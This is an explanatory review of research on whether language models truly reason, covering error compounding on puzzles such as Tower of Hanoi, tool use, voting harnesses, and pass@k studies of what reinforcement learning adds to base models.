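Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, describe how such errors could arise without any randomness in sampling. In their account, the model's attention to earlier text is slightly off, and the inaccuracies add up over a long task until a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on eight repetitive tasks, Hanoi among them, with 200,000 prompts. The formula p^m fitted the results poorly because errors at different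 steps are related. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. Take a model that is right half the time at some length. Under this formula it would be right 94% of the time at half that length and 16% at double, compared with 71% and 25% if errors were independent. Related errors therefore make the fall even steeper. The formula fits well across a variety of tasks, but not all of them, and it fails completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

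### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

Writing the program tests a different ability from listing the moves. It shows that the models can produce the recursive method, but the computer that runs the program makes the moves. Shojaee and colleagues object to tools on similar grounds and compare them to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. They also say that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. If so, it is less surprising that supplying the Hanoi algorithm did not improve the models' results, because they had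 already learned it.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, tested execution separately by giving models a complete strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and allowing no tools. Its Checker Jumping strategy gives a direct rule for choosing each move, unlike the algorithm in the original prompt. The study covered o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low effort, along with reasoning models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

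Asking for one move at a time, in a fresh prompt that contained only the current position, generally worked better than asking for the whole solution. On Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. That would still ruin a long solution, but voting can correct it. Suppose the program keeps sampling answers for a move until one leads by three votes. Even if all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the wrong one wins is

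1 / (1 + ((1 − e) / e)³)

where e is the error rate. At 8%, this is about 1 in 1,500. A model with that error rate on all 255 moves of eight-disk Hanoi would have practically no chance without voting and about an 85% chance with it. Pushkin and Abbé credit an earlier team, Meyerson and colleagues, with a breakthrough on Hanoi using this approach. The title of that team's 2025 paper claims a million steps with zero errors, and a million moves corresponds to twenty disks.

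Like a plurality vote on whole answers, this voting fails where a model usually makes the same mistake, as on some moves in Checker Jumping. With twelve or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few moves and almost always right on the rest. In those errors, it usually picked the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when it wrote down the new position. Different models failed on largely different moves, which suggests that the cause lies more in the models than in the puzzle.

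Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the model a chance to recover. When its answers for a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The program discards plans that contradict the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With twelve checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles one move at a time, 16% with voting and 56% with LEAD. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with seventeen of each colour, which take 323 moves.

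These gains come from more computation and a better harness, since the models didn't change. With thirteen checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution for o4-mini, over 100 times Apple's limit.

### Results with tools

Marcus conceded that many people also fail Hanoi with eight disks, and added that this is why people invented computers, which models can now use too. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates fresh problems for 44 kinds of task, including Hanoi, and leaves out any whose shortest solution wouldn't fit in the model's output. Without tools, accuracy across all tasks dropped by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5 mini and 44% for GPT-5 nano. These figures don't show how much tools helped on Hanoi specifically.

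*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. Its task uses a hidden formula that turns a string of bits into 0 or 1. The formula has many terms, each on or off depending on a few of the bits, and the output is 1 when an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the first terms of the formula and a set of examples, and has to find the next term. It must first cancel the effect of every known term on every example, so the work grows with the number of known terms.

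The formulas are random, so a model can't have memorised them. The known terms are always correct, so a model never has to build on its own earlier mistakes. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the list grew. Both small and frontier models avoided the collapse when they could write and run code. The prompt contained all the necessary information in both conditions, so the models without tools failed because they couldn't carry out the calculation, not because they lacked knowledge.

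A test should allow tools if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but not if the goal is to learn how far to trust a long written argument, because errors in an argument that no program checks can build up in the same way.

### Which claims extend to later models

Without tools, newer models still fail on large enough puzzles, but they can solve larger ones than earlier models could. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at several levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did well at all levels of River Crossing, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles overall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, was among the weakest.

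Some of these results may depend on how the answers were marked. According to the paper's description, the program that checks Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of either colour, though the rules allow jumps only over the opposite colour. "Collapse" in this study also includes answers that the program couldn't read. This may affect the Sudoku results, where most models failed even at the first level, which was meant as a basic check of rules and formatting.

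Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually with difficulty and pattern matching to fail abruptly, and they found abrupt failures. But their own formula for compounding errors predicts a sharp drop in accuracy for any model that makes occasional mistakes, whatever method it uses. A person who follows the Hanoi algorithm correctly on 99% of moves would show the same drop.

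Apple's central measurement therefore holds for the models it tested. Without tools, they failed at Hanoi well within the token limit, even when given an algorithm. The stronger claim, that current approaches may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning, doesn't follow from this. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three-pair River Crossing within weeks of the paper. GPT-5.2, with a supplied strategy and a lot of computation, solved Checker Jumping puzzles of over 300 moves, while the models Apple tested had collapsed at 24.

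GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, so the results on these puzzles don't show where the models of late 2026 would fail without tools. A fair repeat would use only solvable cases, set an output limit well above the length of the answer, and report accuracy per move as well as the share of puzzles solved.

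## Models before and after reinforcement learning, given many attempts

Another way to test whether training improves reasoning is to give the model hundreds of attempts at each of the same problems before and after training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts nearly always fails on a single attempt, so pass@1 can hardly distinguish it from a model that never solves the problem, but pass@k at large k can.

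Researchers use the test to choose between two accounts of what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does. If training only raises the probability of solutions the base model already produces, which they call sharpening, the trained model should lead at pass@1 and the base model should catch up as k grows. If training adds new ability, the trained model should stay ahead at every practical k.

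Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) and concluded in favor of sharpening. The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### Where the base model catches up

One study compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with 128 attempts per problem on MATH-500 and 1,024 on AIME. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The trend was the same in programming and visual mathematics, although the starting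 models there had already had some instruction training.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The gap could be due to chance. If the two models were equally able, four problems that only one of them solved would all be solved by the same model one time in eight.

A larger experiment gives firmer numbers. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

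| Training steps | 821 test problems, pass@1 | 821 test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems at pass@256 than it had before reinforcement learning, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Most of the drop came after step 150. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, while the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

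These results don't support the paper's broader claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. When the team compared six training algorithms, all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at pass@256, and three of them also did on the 821 test problems. Most of those differences are tiny, so short training probably left pass@256 roughly unchanged.

The paper shows its crossing points only as curves. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give exact figures for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

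| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

### Equal attempts are not equal budgets

The trained Qwen3-4B averages about 6,500 tokens per response and the base model about 3,250, so the base model can make 128 attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for 64. At that budget the two are already level, with 52.5% for the base model and 51.9% for the trained model. Counted in tokens, the trained model's lead therefore disappears at about a quarter of the budget that the table suggests.

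Before testing puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues compared the same pairs of thinking and non-thinking models on mathematics tests, giving both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. The non-thinking model writes shorter answers, so it gets more attempts. The two models reached similar pass@k on MATH-500, but the thinking model led on AIME 2024, and by more on AIME 2025.

The paper offers two explanations for the widening gap. Harder problems may need the more elaborate reasoning that thinking provides, so thinking shows an advantage only on those problems. Alternatively, the newer exam may be less contaminated, which fits better with the fact that people scored higher on it.

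Thinking has a real advantage on the newest problems under either explanation. If the older tests are contaminated, a model can reproduce memorized answers with little thinking, so the close result on MATH-500 would understate what thinking adds. MATH-500 also leaves almost no room for a gap at large k, because a 7-billion-parameter base model solves 96% of it in 256 attempts. The Claude comparison is between two modes of one trained model, so it measures the effect of thinking during use and can't show what reinforcement learning added.

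### How far luck can go

Somebody who guesses an AIME answer uniformly at random, from 0 to 999, has a chance of

1 − (999/1000)^k

of being right at least once in k attempts. That is 6% for 64 attempts, 23% for 256 and 63% for 1,000. A model whose faulty working still narrows the answer to 100 candidates, and which guesses among those, would succeed 92% of the time in 256 attempts.

A model that varies its answers is more likely to reach the correct one by luck than a model that keeps repeating the same mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, and the trained model gave 8.0. A large-k comparison on AIME therefore somewhat favours the base model.

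To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues manually reviewed the working for the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and its working was sound at least once for 24 of them. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the model could occasionally guess without any working. The base model solved seven hard problems among the other 18. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the remaining six had at least one sound solution. The base model also caught up with the trained model on those 18 problems, so luck on the guessable ones doesn't explain why the curves cross. However, the AIME check of the working rests on only six problems, while the curves are built from tens of thousands of attempts.

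It can also be hard to decide whether a solution's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print, as a correct example, a base model's solution to a problem asking how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model eventually sets up the right equation, but it then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its answer, 73, is right.

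Programs are much harder to get right by luck because they must pass every hidden test, yet Yue and colleagues found that the base model also caught up on LiveCodeBench. On a later version of LiveCodeBench, however, the developers of AceReason-Nemotron found that their trained model kept its lead at large k. They suspected that base models catch up on other benchmarks by guessing.

### Requiring correct working

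*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written working. It uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the working are correct. For example, if a model gives the right answer in 8 of 1,024 attempts at a problem, but only one of the eight has sound working, its pass@256 on that problem is 90% and its CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

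The comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and not at all on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training problems all had integer answers.

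These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues list it as a main limitation because it sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution. They ran it several times on each solution, compared lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated runs can average out random errors but not a consistent bias. A judge trained on long, orderly solutions might reject terse or messy but valid working from a base model, which would produce the same gap. The opposite error, approving faulty working, would mostly help the base model, which produces more of it. A convincing test would have mathematicians mark a random sample of solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

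The paper also argues mathematically that rewarding answers favours sound working. Suppose a share p of a model's responses have sound working, and that sound working leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty working with a lower probability β. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group. On average,

sound working beats the group by (1 − p)(α − β)

faulty working falls short by p(α − β)

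With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound working earns 0.63 more than the average and faulty working 0.07 less, so training makes sound working more likely. This holds only where α exceeds β, and Wen and colleagues accept that training can otherwise reinforce a bad habit that happens to produce right answers. The argument also does not establish whether training can produce new solutions, because if p is zero, the model has no sound working to reinforce. The theorem describes sharpening towards better working, which both sides of the dispute could accept.

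### Evidence for new ability

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. Liu's team trained for many more steps on a broad mix of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that the trained model is compared with. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the model could explore. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged some loss at pass@k.

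*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, tested agents that search collections of documents. The team trained GLM 4.5 Air for three rounds on writing reports from biomedical abstracts. The best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen by the base model.

That is a big improvement, but the test is slightly different. Reports earn partial credit for each required fact, so the measure is the best score among k attempts. A higher score means better reports, not necessarily more questions solved. Sixteen attempts is also fewer than base models usually needed to catch up in mathematics.

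A second experiment in *KARL* does count solved questions. After a round of training, the model solved at least once 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, although the team had left those questions out of the training data. Part of this could be chance. A base model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16. The paper does not report rerunning the base model on these questions.

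Some of the gain probably came from finishing more attempts within the limit of 200 steps. The base model often reached that limit, but after a round of training the median attempt fell from 50 steps to 20. The agents also have to summarise their own notes when these grow too long, and the trained model had become better at this. When the trained model wrote the summaries for the untrained model, the untrained model's score rose from 44% to 54%.

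*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of GRPO. When every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its reach. The paper's method makes 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what the model can solve, teaches it written solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applies reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues repeated this for three rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

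Pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the total number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 problems that their base models had not and, by subtraction, failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the written solutions came from a teacher model. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. The curriculum result therefore fits their view that new solutions have to come from outside the model.

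Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to check AIME solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% within 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for its base version on four years of AIME problems. A tight token limit or a fault in reading the answers could explain the low scores. If so, some problems were counted as newly solvable because the trained model finished its answer or formatted it properly.

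### Evidence for sharpening

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29.

"Wrong before" meant that the base model failed the problem in a single run that always took the most likely token. When sampled, the base model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, and 16 attempts were enough to solve 91% of them. This makes the result less striking, and it shows that comparing one attempt before training with one after is a misleading way to identify newly solved problems.

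In a related model, Du and colleagues scored whether answers were correct separately from whether they were in the format the marking program required. Early training mainly improved the format. They recovered around 80% of the gain without any training by amplifying a few internal features linked to layout, such as step breaks. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest gain in reasoning.

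*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a small run that shows the classic crossover. After 200 steps of training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points at pass@1, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the number solved fell from 20 to 19, which is too small a change to establish that the model could solve a narrower range of problems. The ten problems the starting model never solved also stayed unsolved, which is more informative, though ten is few and the training was short. Verma treats the result as decisive only for that set-up, and cancelled a longer run because of it. The starting model could already think at length, so it had already been trained beyond a base model.

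The same training run did much clearer damage on AIME with thinking switched on, where the model's average score over several runs fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. A 14-billion-parameter model kept its score after training that froze its original weights and updated only a small add-on. A loss after reinforcement learning can therefore come from how the developer updates the weights rather than from the rewards.

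### Borrowing one token in 25

To find out what the trained model had learned, Zhang and colleagues mixed it with its base model. At each step, their program uses the trained model's most likely next token if it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens come from the trained model, yet the mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain at pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

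At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its 5.9-point lead over the base model falls just short of statistical significance. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore understates the value of its choices, because training also made its responses more alike. The comparison favors the mixture, which runs both models for every token. It also doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

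They also tested sharpening directly, using a sampling method that exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. On MATH-500, this raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain, partly because more responses ended without an answer. Reinforcement learning evidently does more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences, because it also changes which choices the model prefers at particular points, even if each of those choices was available before.

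### Model size, training length and task

Model size doesn't explain the conflicting results. Base models caught up at 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the curriculum gains came from models of 7 and 8 billion. Most open studies stop at 32 billion because of the cost. Outsiders can't run this comparison on leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra because their developers don't release the base models. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems show that it can find arguments nobody had published, but not whether its base model would have found them in thousands of attempts.

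Longer training narrowed the model's range in Yue and colleagues' experiment and improved accuracy in Du and colleagues'. These results are compatible, because Du and colleagues didn't measure pass@k at the end of the longer run. The variety of the problems may matter more than the number of steps. Yue and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 mathematics problems throughout, while *ProRL* used many kinds of task. Separating the effect of variety from that of training length would require long training on a narrow set and on a broad one, with everything else the same.

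Task length could explain why results for search agents look so different from those for competition mathematics. Suppose a task needs ten steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes the task about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the model completes the task 11% of the time. A test with 1,000 attempts would then appear to show a new ability, even though sharpening alone could explain the improvement at every step.

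That example shows a weakness in the question. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts a base model could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on k staying within a practical range. "New ability" then means a solution that the base model wouldn't find within a practical number of attempts, and the answer depends on what number counts as practical.

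### What greater reliability is worth

Sharpening is useful because most users get one answer and can't tell whether it is right. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 50%, the average number of attempts needed falls from 20 to 2. Sharpening can also correct a plurality vote by making the right answer the most common one. The base model's wider range is useful mainly where a program can check the answer, as with code run against hidden tests or proofs written in Lean.

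A model can become more reliable without learning to reason about problems it couldn't solve before. Its score may rise because of better formatting or recall, as the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 showed. A model can also answer reliably without reasoning soundly. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the reasoning behind a substantial share of those correct answers was still flawed.
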